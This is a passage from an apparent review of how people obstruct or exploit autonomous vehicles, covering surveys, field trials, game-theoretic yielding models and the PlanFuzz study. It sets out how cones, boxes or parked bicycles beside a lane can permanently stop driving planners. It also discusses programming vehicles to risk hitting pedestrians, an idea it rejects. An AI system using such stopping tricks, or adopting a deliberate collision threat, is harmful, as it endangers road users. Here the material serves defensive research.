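The researchers suggested that AVs might need to look and behave like ordinary cars to avoid this treatment. The result does not show that disguise would work, because everyone watched the same video and nobody met a real AV, marked or unmarked. The study found that people's leniency depends on having the victim in mind. A driver who deliberately brakes in front of a robotaxi certainly has it in mind, but one who cuts it off in heavy traffic may not have noticed that it is a robotaxi.

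Robots' perceived lack of a mind may not fully explain why people abuse them. In *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, Keijsers and Bartneck (2018) measured how much participants verbally abused a virtual robot after receiving cues that usually lead people to dehumanize one another. The abuse was related to how much of a mind participants saw in the robot. But making participants feel powerful, which tends to increase cruelty between people, reduced their abuse of the robot. This may be because some participants found the robot threatening and a sense of power reassured them.

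*Pay Them No Mind* (Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, 2021) found that people who explicitly credited a robot with a mind were no less likely to mistreat it. Similarly, most of the children in Osaka thought of Robovie II as human-like, and about half believed it could perceive what they were doing to it. Giving a delivery robot a face and a name may therefore do little to protect it. Laboratory studies probably understate the worst behaviour, because participants know that researchers are watching and ethics boards limit what researchers can ask them to do.

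### Frustration, fear for jobs and protest

Some people are angry with the vehicles themselves. In another survey that Liu described, 622 people rated how angry various annoying manoeuvres would make them, and they reported more anger when an AV was responsible than when a human driver was. On real roads, slow vehicles can irritate other drivers. The Minnesota Department of Transportation sponsored a study after hearing anecdotes about drivers aggressively following a low-speed automated shuttle and overtaking it at crosswalks.

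The fullest record of people's objections comes from San Francisco. Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed 325 comments that the public sent to the California Public Utilities Commission between February 2020 and August 2023. The commission was deciding whether robotaxis could charge fares. Most commenters had encountered the cars as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers, and only a few had ridden in one.

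Many of the people who complained described things they had seen. One watched driverless cars stop in the middle lane at a green light while ambulances were trying to pass. Another timed a car that took ten minutes to back out of a junction after stopping behind a fire engine. A bus passenger waited 20 minutes behind a stationary car, then gave up and walked. The city's fire department had logged similar problems, so it would be wrong to dismiss these complaints as hostility to new technology.

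Other writers objected to surveillance. Some feared that the authorities would use the cars' recordings against people, including those seeking abortions. Recordings did reach the police in the Denver and San Francisco cases, so that part of the fear is realistic, although those recordings showed attacks on the cars themselves. Several writers resented being "guinea pigs" in an experiment they had not agreed to, and others complained that the police could not ticket a driverless car. Blind and older people worried about getting to the car and about having no driver to help them. Writers also raised concerns about taxi drivers' livelihoods.

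The commission also heard from some cyclists and pedestrians who felt safer around robotaxis than around human drivers, because the cars kept to the speed limit, stopped fully at stop signs and left plenty of room.

Nordhoff also counted how often each theme appeared in the 2,283 sentences. Dangerous encounters and the lack of eye contact or other communication came up in 76 sentences each, blocked traffic in 52, privacy in 42, lack of public consent in 25 and unemployment in 19. These counts are rough because a sentence counted only if it contained at least two of the keywords chosen for a theme. Nordhoff counted no sentences about illegal driving despite quoting five comments on it, and only one about safety benefits despite quoting eight comments that praised them. On this evidence, fear for jobs was a real concern but probably not the main one.

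Nordhoff regards resistance as a response to perceived threats. It can be passive (such as making excuses), active (such as speaking out or forming coalitions) or aggressive (such as sabotage). Nordhoff argues that companies and officials should treat it as a possible sign of legitimate concerns rather than as an obstacle to overcome. That is a good reason to take the comments seriously, but writing to a regulator is lawful, and the comments do not show what leads an objector to block cars instead.

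Safe Street Rebel, the group behind the 2023 coning campaign, had some of the same complaints. Such protesters want the service to change or end, so making the cars harder to stop would not address their grievance. Keeping the cars out of the way of fire engines would address part of it.

### What people do on the road

Most of the surveys asked people to imagine a situation, and people are poor at predicting their own behaviour. They may also be reluctant to admit that they drive aggressively. These errors should affect answers about AVs and human drivers in similar ways, so the difference Liu and colleagues found in 2020 is more trustworthy than the scores. But in another survey, Liu and a colleague asked about polite driving, such as keeping a proper distance, and people reported similar intentions towards AVs and ordinary cars.

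*It's just another car driving*, by Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, reports interviews with 52 people in US cities about their own encounters with driverless cars while walking, cycling or driving. The most common responses were being more cautious, letting the car pass, and waving or staring at it. Some people had taken advantage of the cars by cutting them off, slowing them down or crossing recklessly in front of them. The sample is too small and selective to show how common this is, and people may leave out their worst behaviour, but the interviews suggest that ordinary residents are more often careful than hostile.

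Observing drivers directly avoids relying on what they say. *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2019 study in which researchers drove the same car around motorways in Maryland, sometimes unmarked and sometimes labelled "self-driving" with a pod of equipment on the roof. A researcher in the back seat noted how passing drivers behaved, while sensors measured the gaps to other vehicles. The percentages below come from the team's counts.

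| Behaviour of nearby drivers | Unmarked car | Car labelled "self-driving" |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at it for more than two seconds while passing | 2.9% | 29.6% |
| Moved to a lane further away while passing | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| Followed less than a second behind for at least 20 seconds | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| Cut in less than 0.6 seconds ahead when entering its lane | 11.8% | 13.5% |

Drivers were about ten times as likely to stare at the labelled car, and people in 28 passing vehicles appeared to take photos or videos of it. The differences in tailgating and cutting in were not statistically significant, though the margin of error for cutting in allows for a modest increase of about five percentage points. Drivers also had little reason to exploit the car, because it was on a fast road with nobody trying to cross in front of it and a person was visible in the driver's seat.

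A 2022 field experiment by Soni, Reddy and colleagues, which Liu cites, had a different result. Drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of an approaching car that looked automated than in front of one that was clearly human-driven, and they left less room after overtaking it. Both behaviours are minor and save the driver a second or two. Together with the Maryland results, they suggest that people exploit AVs when they have something to gain and mostly just stare at them otherwise.

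Both kinds of behaviour could change as AVs become familiar. Jenness and colleagues think hardly any of the drivers they observed had met such a car before, and curiosity about something new usually fades. But drivers can only learn how far an AV will give way by meeting it repeatedly, so aggression to save time may grow as curiosity fades. Jenness and colleagues warn that illegal overtaking could appear once the cars are common.

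Recorded attacks don't show whether interference fades as people get used to the vehicles. The Denver eggings came in the first months of a new service, which would fit a reaction to novelty, but people in San Francisco were still smashing robotaxis in 2026, years after the cars had become familiar. A study that followed the same streets from the launch of a service could show how interference changes over time.

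## Does a vehicle that always yields invite obstruction?

Drivers say they are willing to push in front of AVs, which suggests that the behaviour that makes these vehicles safe also gives people a reason to get in their way. Researchers have studied this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Some argue that a vehicle must occasionally refuse to yield to make progress in a busy street.

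### Crosswalk chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies the game to a car and a pedestrian meeting at a crosswalk. US law gives the pedestrian priority there, but Millard-Ball told UC Santa Cruz that the authorities almost never enforce it. In most places pedestrians let the car go first, because a collision would hurt them far more than the driver, who might be drunk or distracted. In Manhattan, pedestrians often insist on their right of way, so drivers expect it and usually slow down. In Millard-Ball's model, the pedestrian yielded to a human driver but walked out in front of a self-driving car, which waited.

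A small example shows why. Suppose that stepping out saves the pedestrian T seconds if the vehicle stops, and that a collision would be as bad as losing C seconds. If p is the chance that the vehicle fails to stop, stepping out brings an average gain of

(1 − p) × T − p × C

This is above zero whenever

p < T / (T + C)

When p = 0, a pedestrian gains by stepping out, no matter how little time it saves or how severe a collision would be. The table gives the threshold for some other cases.

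| Cost of a collision to the pedestrian | Threshold if stepping out saves 3 s | Threshold if it saves 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 50% | 77% |
| 100 seconds | 2.9% | 9.1% |
| 1 million seconds (about 12 days) | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1.26 billion seconds (40 years) | 1 in 420 million | 1 in 126 million |

Pedestrians don't make this calculation at the kerb, but it shows that even a tiny risk should deter someone who takes collisions seriously. Their decision depends on their own estimate of p, which may be well above or below the true value.

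Millard-Ball's result assumes that the car has room to brake, and no driving system can make p zero at every distance. A car at 50 km/h needs about 21 m to stop, as calculated earlier, so it may hit anyone who steps out closer than that even if it brakes. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) uses a crossing time of 2.67 seconds, in which the same car covers 37 m. A pedestrian who steps out further away than that gets across even if the car never brakes. Between 21 and 37 m, the pedestrian can't get clear by walking and has to trust the car to brake. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) calls such a range the trust zone. At 20 km/h the zone runs from about 5 to 15 m, so in slow city traffic people can step out quite close to a car and still expect it to stop.

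In Michieli and Badia's game, the pedestrian moves first and the car responds. Solving the game starts with the car's decision, because it comes last. Once somebody is in the road, braking delays the car by a few seconds and hitting them would be far worse, so the car brakes. The pedestrian can foresee this and steps out. A threat to drive on would not deter the pedestrian, who knows that braking would still be the car's better option when the time came. The threat would be credible only if somebody programmed the car in advance to carry it out.

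### From yielding to freezing

A robot planning a path through a crowd can freeze even when no one is exploiting it. Trautman and Krause described this as the freezing robot problem in 2010. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot that is unsure where each person will walk rules out everywhere they might go, until it has no path left. Better prediction alone does not solve this, because even a robot that knew everyone's path exactly could freeze if it did not expect people to make room for it, as they do for one another. Engineers can program a robot to expect that cooperation, but this won't help against someone who has decided not to move.

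How badly yielding slows a vehicle depends on how many people cross. Suppose a car waits for a gap of g seconds at a crossing where people arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second, and all take priority. Its average wait is

(e^(λg) − 1 − λg) / λ

A car that needs a five-second gap between pedestrians waits 1.5 seconds if one person arrives every ten seconds on average. The wait grows to 17 seconds with one person every two seconds, and to 142 seconds with one every second. A car that always yields would therefore lose almost no time in a quiet suburb but could get stuck outside a railway station at rush hour.

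Millard-Ball's prediction is about cities where most cars drive themselves. A passenger's trip would resemble "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children", a phrase quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*. People might switch to walking and cycling, and planners could respond by closing city centres to cars or fencing pedestrians in. Millard-Ball had not tested the theory on real vehicles.

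*Space invaders* (2020), an earlier paper by Camara and Fox, reports that always giving way proved a serious drawback in trials of driverless minibuses in La Rochelle and Trikala. But robotaxis cover millions of miles a year in San Francisco, so pedestrians there have not brought them to a standstill. This may be partly because most of the cars around them still have human drivers. Suppose one human driver in 10,000 fails to stop, driverless cars always stop, and a pedestrian who would save ten seconds by stepping out considers a collision as bad as losing a million seconds. If the pedestrian can't tell which cars are driverless, stepping out is worthwhile only when more than about 90% of cars are driverless.

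Robotaxis, however, are easy to recognise, so they get little of this protection. Some developers have said that other road users may behave differently around labelled vehicles and stop them from working properly. The research project Driverless Futures reported this in its reply to a 2018 consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, but countered with the principle that people have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine. Unmarked cars would be safer from exploitation only because pedestrians distrust human drivers, so that advantage would shrink as human drivers became rarer.

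### Sequential Chicken

In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara, Markkula and colleagues (2018) designed a game called Sequential Chicken to work out how a vehicle could avoid losing every encounter. A vehicle and a pedestrian approach the point where their paths cross. The model divides their paths into squares and time into turns. On each turn, both players simultaneously choose SLOW (one square) or FAST (two squares). They cannot stop or swerve, and they can signal only through their speed.

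Both players want to get past the crossing point quickly, and they lose time with each turn. If both are within the last two squares at once, they crash and each is penalized. The crash zone covers two squares so that a player moving FAST cannot jump over it.

Let v(y, x) be the pair of average results, one for each player, when the vehicle is y squares from the crossing point, the pedestrian is x squares away and both play as well as possible. One turn leads to one of four new positions:

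| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle SLOW | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| Vehicle FAST | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

The value v(y, x) is the result of playing this two-by-two game at its Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The equation defines the value of each position recursively, from the values of later positions. Both players always move forward, so every game ends with somebody getting across or with a crash. A computer can find the values by working backwards from those endings.

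A single turn shows why the solution includes a small chance of not yielding. A player who goes while the other yields gains T, a player who yields gains nothing, and each loses C if both go. If the vehicle always yielded, the pedestrian would always go. Going is no better than yielding for the pedestrian if the vehicle goes with probability T/(T + C), the same threshold as before. By the same reasoning, the pedestrian goes with the same probability. With T = 3 seconds and C = 100 seconds, each goes 2.9% of the time, and both go in about one encounter in 1,200. If C is a million seconds, both go in about one encounter in 111 billion.

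In the full game, the players have several turns in which to yield. Their chance of yielding on any one turn starts low and rises as they get closer. When only one yields, the other passes first.

Fox and colleagues concluded that when position is the only signal, the best strategies for both players must include some chance of a collision. They saw this as a reason to look for other signals that would reduce that chance.

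A threat works only if people notice it, which is a problem for this idea even if the one-in-111-billion figure makes it look almost harmless. No pedestrian could tell from experience whether a car's chance of driving on was three in a million or zero. Real vehicles also sometimes fail to stop by accident, for example because they fail to detect a person. If that happens more often than the threshold, a calculating pedestrian already has enough reason to wait, so a deliberate threat is unnecessary. If people step out regardless, they are ignoring small risks and would probably ignore a small programmed one too.

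### A trial with a real vehicle

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the model on 27 volunteers, who each made 20 crossings in front of a small one-passenger vehicle. While a collision was possible, the vehicle's software used the game every half second to choose between full speed and half speed. The researchers set its crash cost at 100 seconds. For safety, they limited the vehicle to 0.2 m/s and had the volunteers take small steps so that they walked about 3.5 times more slowly than usual. A safety operator sat in the vehicle and could cut the power to its motors at any time.

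The researchers recorded 5,773 data points. In 572 of them, the two paths conflicted because both players would have reached the crossing point at about the same time. The pedestrian won 57% of these conflicts and the vehicle 43%. Hardly any pedestrians had yielded when they were still 4 m from the crossing point, but nearly all had by the time they reached it, unless the vehicle had yielded first. This pattern closely matched the model, which fit best when it counted a crash as a loss of three seconds. This means that the volunteers behaved as if being hit was no worse than a three-second wait.

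The 57% is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after each crossing the pedestrian won and further away after each one the pedestrian lost. This produced more close contests but also pushed the score towards an even split. The trial had no comparison with a vehicle that always yielded, so it cannot show that the threat made pedestrians give way more often.

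The low crash cost makes sense because the vehicle moved at about one-seventieth of the speed of a car at 50 km/h, and the volunteers knew that somebody would stop it. The model also counts a near miss as a crash if both players are in the last squares. Camara and Fox describe an earlier laboratory study in which pairs of people walked towards each other, which also gave a cost of about three seconds. When Camara and Fox used virtual reality, where the car could "hit" people, the cost was nearly infinite. Soni and Fox present their trial as the first real-world validation of the virtual reality results. It supports the idea that people yield more as they get closer, but its crash cost matches the laboratory figure and is far below the virtual reality one.

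The safety operator made three emergency stops in 540 crossings. The volunteers involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. Although few, these stops show a weakness in the whole approach, because the software's threat did not deter these volunteers, who expected a person to overrule it. Other volunteers may have relied on the operator too, without going far enough to force a stop, and this would also have lowered the fitted crash cost.

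An independent emergency brake would also undermine a commercial vehicle's threat if the public knew about the brake. Soni and Fox had to delete pedestrians from the map their vehicle used to avoid obstacles to make its threat possible. They acknowledge that this was a severe safety risk, which they controlled through the operator's switch. To keep the threat, a manufacturer would have to remove the emergency brake and try to justify that to a regulator.

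The trial also assumed that both players had the same amount to lose, but a pedestrian on a road has far more to lose than a car. Soni and Fox state that a stronger vehicle yields less often while the pedestrian's behaviour stays the same. Camara and Fox state that the weaker player yields more often. The single-turn game above contradicts both, because each player's chance of going depends on how much the other would lose in a crash, so the pedestrian goes more often against a car with little to lose. How often a car risks hitting someone would therefore depend on which solution its programmers had picked.

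### Punishment by delay

A vehicle can also punish people by making them wait. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested this in an online game about a one-lane bridge. A self-driving car approached from one side and a participant's car from the other. The car that started closer had the right of way, but the participant could drive onto the bridge out of turn, and a cautious self-driving car would then back off.

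In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other (the follower) chooses the best reply. Call the leader's strategy π_A, the follower's best reply to it M(π_A), and the average payoffs of leader and follower V_A and V_B. A Stackelberg punishment is the strategy that solves

maximise V_A(π_A, M(π_A)), subject to V_B(π_A, M(π_A)) ≤ θ

The car maximizes its own payoff while keeping the bully's payoff at or below a cap, θ. Without the cap, it would cross the bridge first every time. If its only objective were to minimize the bully's payoff, it would block the bridge forever.

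Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took. Cooper and colleagues set θ at two cents, so the car held up the participant for 18 seconds before finishing its crossing. It did this only in the round after a participant had bullied it, then cooperated again unless the bullying resumed.

The control group of 18 people faced a car that was always cautious, and 37 others faced a car that punished bullying. In the control group, 16 people bullied the car at least once, and all 16 did it again. In the other group, 31 people bullied the car, and 14 of them stopped after the first time, a difference that would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0016). The other 17 bullied the car again after it had punished them, though most gave up within a few rounds.

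The punishing car also sounded its horn, both when someone bullied it and throughout the punishment. The horn may explain part of the effect, since drivers in Changsha who received a message from an AV also reported less intention to go first. Participants' comments suggest that the delay mattered more. Cooper and colleagues accept that only a further experiment could separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay.

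A larger problem is that everyone in the experiment was certain to meet the same car again. In the simplified game used to calculate the punishment, crossing first rather than second was worth two cents, and the punishment cost the participant eight to ten cents in the next round. Bullying therefore loses money on average once the chance of meeting a car that has a record of it exceeds roughly 20 to 25%. A pedestrian in a large city is unlikely to meet the same robotaxi twice in a week, so the whole fleet would have to recognise people and share a record of their behaviour.

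That might be practical for drivers, whose cars have number plates. For pedestrians it would probably require face recognition. Camara and Fox point out that European data protection law requires consent for processing data about individuals, and that treating people differently by age or gender instead could conflict with equality law. The punishment also affects the wrong people, because an 18-second block on a real bridge would delay the car's own passenger and everyone queuing behind.

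### Is a deliberate chance of collision acceptable?

The two Law Commissions asked whether it would ever be acceptable to program a vehicle to "edge through" pedestrians, with some chance of injuring anyone who did not move. Of the 125 people and organisations that responded, about 60 were strongly against it and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with conditions.

Charles Fox, who helped to develop Sequential Chicken, supported the idea most strongly. He argued that a vehicle must be able to hit people, or harm them in some smaller way, because other road users would otherwise always take priority. He compared this to nuclear deterrence, in which carrying out the threat would be extremely rare. The driverless car company Wayve expected that vehicles would have to edge through in most city centres. The law firm Mills & Reeve and the developer FiveAI saw nothing wrong with pedestrians expecting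 some risk, as they do with ordinary cars, if they stepped out when they should not.

Many opponents worried about disabled people. A blind or deaf pedestrian may not know the car is coming, and a wheelchair user may not be able to get out of the way in time. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart had themselves given the example of a group standing round a casualty in the road. Unlike a human driver, a driverless car might not recognise why they were not moving.

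These objections rule out a programmed chance of collision. Deterrence can influence only people who notice the threat and can respond to it, but the collisions would also injure people who cannot. Sequential Chicken does not account for who has priority, so even some people with every right to be there would be at risk. At a crosswalk, the vehicle would threaten pedestrians for crossing where the law gives them priority. The car on Cooper and colleagues' bridge at least punished only drivers who had broken the rule.

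Camara and Fox now reject deliberate collisions as well, calling them "clearly an undesirable and unethical solution". They note that a court might regard a death caused by such programming as premeditated, which could make it murder rather than manslaughter.

Edging forward is easier to defend if the vehicle always stops before touching anyone. In its response, Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, accepted edging on that condition. The Freight Transport Association accepted edging among moving people, who could get past the vehicle, but not towards people standing still.

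*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a cautious car does not have to stop. The car approaches a father and daughter who want to cross, and it can keep its speed, slow down or stop. If both sides make the safest choice, the car stops and the family waits, so neither moves. If the car keeps its speed and the family unexpectedly crosses, the result is disastrous. In the paper's method, each side guards against moderate departures from what it expects the other to do, and with a suitable setting the car slows down while the family waits. The car keeps moving without a programmed chance of hitting anyone. However, the family waits only because it is also being careful, and a person who is sure the car will brake can still walk out in front of it.

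### Closeness instead of contact

Camara and Fox propose instead that the vehicle make pushy pedestrians uncomfortable by driving close to them. They use the anthropologist Edward Hall's zones of personal space: intimate (up to 0.45 m), personal (up to 1.2 m), social (up to 3.6 m) and public (beyond that). Coming close harms people far less than hitting them, so the vehicle would have to do it far more often to have the same effect.

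Suppose a pedestrian finds an uncomfortably close approach as unpleasant as losing three seconds. By the threshold formula, if stepping out in front of the vehicle saves three seconds, the vehicle has to come that close at least half the time to deter them. If stepping out saves ten seconds, it has to do so at least 77% of the time. Being crowded by cars would become a normal part of walking through a city.

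It would also be slow if done safely. With the delay and braking used earlier for a car, a vehicle 1 m from someone can stop in time only if it is moving at less than about 1.6 m/s, roughly walking pace, and this assumes that the person does not step or fall towards it. A small delivery robot could approach people at that speed without losing much time, but a robotaxi that had slowed to that speed would already be largely obstructed.

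People can object to a driverless car at greater distances than Hall's zones suggest. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley Crosswalk* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a complaint about a robotaxi that stopped within 13 feet (4 m) of a two-year-old who had fallen while crossing. Waymo said the car would not have hit her. A stop 4 m away is just outside the social zone, but it still frightened a parent. One incident involving a small child is not evidence of how adults in general would react, but a car that deliberately came within a metre of people could draw many more complaints.

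Other suggestions include warning sounds, sprays of water and screens that shame people in public. A spoken warning is the easiest to justify because it also helps someone who hasn't noticed the vehicle. Water and public shaming are punishments, and the vehicle would have to be sure that the person deserved them. Camara and Fox say it is unclear whether deliberately causing even minor harm to the public is legal.

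### People who want the vehicle to stop

All these proposals assume that the other person wants to get somewhere. A protester or a robber wants the vehicle to stay where it is, so delaying them is no punishment, and a vehicle that held its position on the bridge would give them what they wanted. In Cooper and colleagues' formula, suppose the obstructor gains exactly what the vehicle loses, so that V_B = −V_A. Capping the obstructor's payoff at θ then means requiring the vehicle's payoff to be at least −θ. The vehicle already tries to maximize its payoff, so the formula gives it no extra way to punish the obstructor.

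The threat of a collision is also less of a deterrent to people who block vehicles on purpose. Someone willing to spend an hour blocking a car values stopping it at 3,600 seconds or more. If that person considers a collision as bad as losing a million seconds, the vehicle would have to drive on in about one encounter in 280 to deter them, compared with one in 100,000 for a pedestrian who wants to save ten seconds. The vehicle has usually already stopped, so carrying out the threat would mean driving towards a person who is standing still. Even the Freight Transport Association, which supported some edging forward, ruled that out.

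The law can deter such people without the vehicle having to threaten anyone. In Britain it is already an offence to obstruct free passage along a highway, and several respondents to the consultation suggested a specific offence of obstructing automated vehicles, with the vehicle's recordings as evidence. Sustrans, a walking and cycling charity, opposed any new law that would stop people crossing where they wish. A group representing managers of public paths said that most rural roads have no pavement, so people have to walk in the road. An offence limited to deliberate obstruction would address much of this concern, but prosecutors would have to prove intent. The police would also have to find the person, which can be hard even with video, as in Denver.

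For the vehicle itself to deter obstruction, the obstructor must also be there when it responds. The activists who put cones on robotaxis in San Francisco could walk away, and nothing the car did afterwards would delay or endanger them.

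## Can ordinary objects keep a vehicle from moving?

A traffic cone can keep a robotaxi stopped long after the person who placed it has left. In tests, cardboard boxes and parked bicycles have also stopped driverless vehicles, even when the objects were entirely outside the lane. The planning software can keep a vehicle from moving even when its sensors detect every object correctly.

### Blockages, cones and harmless objects

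A van parked across a single-lane street leaves an autonomous car no room to pass, so the car is right to stop. Better software could only help it turn round or find another route.

A car could often drive round or over a cone, but the cone stops traffic because it signals that the area behind it is closed, perhaps because of a hole or people working there. Sensors can detect the cone but not who put it there or whether they had the authority. In Denver, the man also physically blocked the robotaxis by parking his own car in front of them before setting out his cones. Tangermann writes that cones stop Waymo's cars because the cars treat them as marking no-go zones and because the cones can block their cameras, but the article cites nobody at Waymo for either explanation.

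If Waymo made its cars respond less to cones, they would be harder to trap but more dangerous around roadworks. Its cars already sometimes drive into places they should avoid. ABC11's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) gives a passenger's account of a car that went through the cones on a highway and then sped up. TechSpot's *A driverless Waymo car wandered into a farmers market* (2026) describes another that drove into a market in Denver.

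A box on the verge does not block the lane, and a competent driver would carry on past it. A planner that stops for it is too cautious, and anyone who knows this can use a box to stop the vehicle. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of this weakness in *Too Afraid to Drive* and called it semantic denial of service. An ordinary denial-of-service attack overloads a computer until it can no longer do its job. The semantic kind presents a vehicle with a scene that makes its decision logic over-cautious, so that it fails to complete its trip or arrives very late. They counted permanent stops, emergency stops, and necessary turns or lane changes that the vehicle gave up.

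### How PlanFuzz searches for needless stops

Wan and colleagues built a fuzzer called PlanFuzz to find such scenes before an attacker does. A fuzzer runs software on many varied inputs to see which ones make it fail.

The attacker in the threat model must obey traffic rules and can leave common objects by the road, drive a car or walk nearby, but cannot touch the vehicle's sensors or software. Putting something directly in the vehicle's path does not count as an attack, because stopping for it would be correct. PlanFuzz itself needs the planner's source code, since it is intended for the developers.

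PlanFuzz tests the part of the planner that decides whether to cruise, stop or change lanes. It gives the planner the true position, size and type of every object, so a perception error cannot cause a stop.

An automatic test also has to recognise when a stop is wrong. A simulator can detect a collision easily, but a needless stop looks the same as a sensible one. Wan and colleagues solved this with planning invariants, which are conditions under which the vehicle ought to keep going. Each invariant names a driving situation, sets limits on the objects nearby and states what the vehicle should do. For following a lane on a single-lane road, it amounts to:

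(every static object is outside the lane) and (every pedestrian is off the road and not heading towards it) and (every other vehicle is following behind or in the oncoming lane) → the vehicle does not stop

The researchers wrote invariants for eight situations, including junctions and parking, based on common driving norms such as those in a driver's handbook. The limits are strict enough that most violations are hard to defend as good driving. Pedestrians are the most debatable case, because many careful drivers would slow down for somebody standing beside a crosswalk, though they would not wait there indefinitely.

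PlanFuzz starts from a simulated drive in which the vehicle behaves normally. It adds objects at random, moves any that break the invariant's limits to a permitted position, and runs the planner. If the planner stops the vehicle, PlanFuzz has found a flaw. If not, it must determine whether the scene came close to causing a stop. It can't use the planner's decision for this, because the decision is "drive on" whether the margin was wide or narrow.

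PlanFuzz therefore examines the comparisons inside the code. Suppose a planner declares a lane blocked when the free width falls below 2.0 m. One scene leaves 3.0 m free and another leaves 2.1 m. The vehicle drives on in both, but the second scene is only 0.1 m from the wrong decision, so it is the better one to vary further. For the comparisons that lead directly to a stop, PlanFuzz adds up

D = Σ c(p) × d(p)

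Here c(p) is the number of steps in the code's logic between comparison p and the decision to stop. d(p) equals 1 if the planner never reached that comparison, and falls towards 0 as the two compared values approach each other. If the largest gap so far was 1.0 m, d(p) is 1.0 for the first scene and 0.1 for the second. Comparisons that affect the decision less directly have less weight in the sum. PlanFuzz keeps the scenes with the lowest totals, alters and recombines them, and repeats this until it finds a violation or stops making progress.

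### Nine flaws in three planners

The researchers tested two versions of the planner in Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, and one in Autoware, another open-source system. They found nine flaws. Eight could keep a vehicle from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently, and the ninth caused an emergency stop.

| Driving situation | Flaws | What the planner got wrong | Worst result |
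|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 3 | Demanded too much space from roadside objects (two flaws) or from vehicles in other lanes (one) | Permanent stop (two), emergency stop (one) |
| Changing lanes | 1 | Counted a vehicle behind it as occupying the next lane | Never reaches its destination |
| Using the oncoming lane to pass a stationary vehicle | 2 | Mistook the stationary vehicle for part of a queue, or mixed up its measurements of separate objects | Permanent stop |
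| Junction with traffic lights | 2 | Stopped for a pedestrian who was standing off the road or walking away | Permanent stop |
| Junction with stop signs | 1 | Counted a parked bicycle as waiting for its turn | Permanent stop |

Seven of the flaws were in both versions of Apollo, and the researchers confirmed that all seven remained in version 6.0, then the latest. The other two were in Autoware.

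PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each flaw. Without the distance measure it took 208 seconds, and without the step that moves objects to permitted positions it took 165. A standard fuzzer with neither feature found no flaws in 24 hours. These comparisons used only starting points from which the full version had already succeeded, so they probably overstate its advantage. Wan and colleagues checked every flaw by hand and found no false alarms, but PlanFuzz cannot show that a planner has no flaws left.

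The researchers tested three of the flaws in a simulator running a complete driving system, including perception and control. In one run, Autoware stopped about 10 m short of some boxes beside an empty lane. It was still there half an hour later, and according to its code it would never have moved. The researchers also drove a real car by hand past two objects beside a lane marked out in a car park, then ran Autoware's software on the recordings. It detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. Real sensor data can therefore trigger the flaw, but no real vehicle stopped, because a person was driving.

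### Why a clear lane can count as blocked

The lane-following flaws come from fixed safety margins. Suppose a lane is 3.2 m wide and the vehicle 2.0 m. A box stands just outside the lane on each side, and the planner insists on staying 0.7 m from any object. It subtracts the margin twice:

3.2 − 0.7 − 0.7 = 1.8 m

That is less than the vehicle's width, so the planner declares the lane blocked. Yet a vehicle in the middle of the lane would have 0.6 m to spare on each side. In general, with a lane of width w, a vehicle of width b and a margin m, the vehicle stops whenever

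w − 2m < b

Each margin is reasonable by itself. With a box on only one side, the vehicle would have 2.5 m to use and would drive past.

The vehicle stays stopped because the boxes don't move. The planner repeats the subtraction many times a second and always gets the same result. Waiting works for most pedestrians, who soon walk on, but not for boxes. On a road with several lanes the vehicle might change lanes, but on a single-lane road it stays where it is and blocks the traffic behind it.

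Five of the other flaws came from misjudging what a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian was about to do. Only one of the nine, the mixed-up measurements, was probably a programming mistake. The other eight came from overly cautious rules or settings.

### What the repairs cost

A patch could correct the programming mistake without making the vehicle less careful than its developers intended. Wan and colleagues thought the other eight flaws would be much harder to fix, because they come from caution that also prevents collisions.

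Reducing the margin is the simplest fix. With a margin of 0.6 m, the vehicle in the example would just fit. But the margin allows for errors in measured positions and for imperfect steering, and it gives the vehicle some room if a person steps out from behind a box. A smaller fixed margin would apply everywhere, including when the vehicle passes parked cars at 50 km/h. The developers may have chosen the larger margin after careful testing.

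A margin that shrinks as the vehicle slows down is more promising. With the delay and braking from the earlier car example, a vehicle stops in about 1.9 m from 10 km/h, compared with 20.7 m from 50 km/h. At the lower speed, it could creep between the boxes with much less risk to anyone who stepped out, though it could still hit someone who appeared less than 1.9 m ahead. Warehouse robots already change the size of their protective fields with speed. Wan and colleagues warned that on roads the margin would also have to account for the vehicle's size and the road conditions, and left the design to future work. Even with a well-designed margin, someone could still slow down every passing vehicle with a few boxes.

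Planners could also get better at judging whether a person intends to cross. A vehicle might wait a few seconds for someone standing at the kerb, then move off slowly if they stay still. This is dangerous if the person was waiting for a gap and steps out as the vehicle starts to move.

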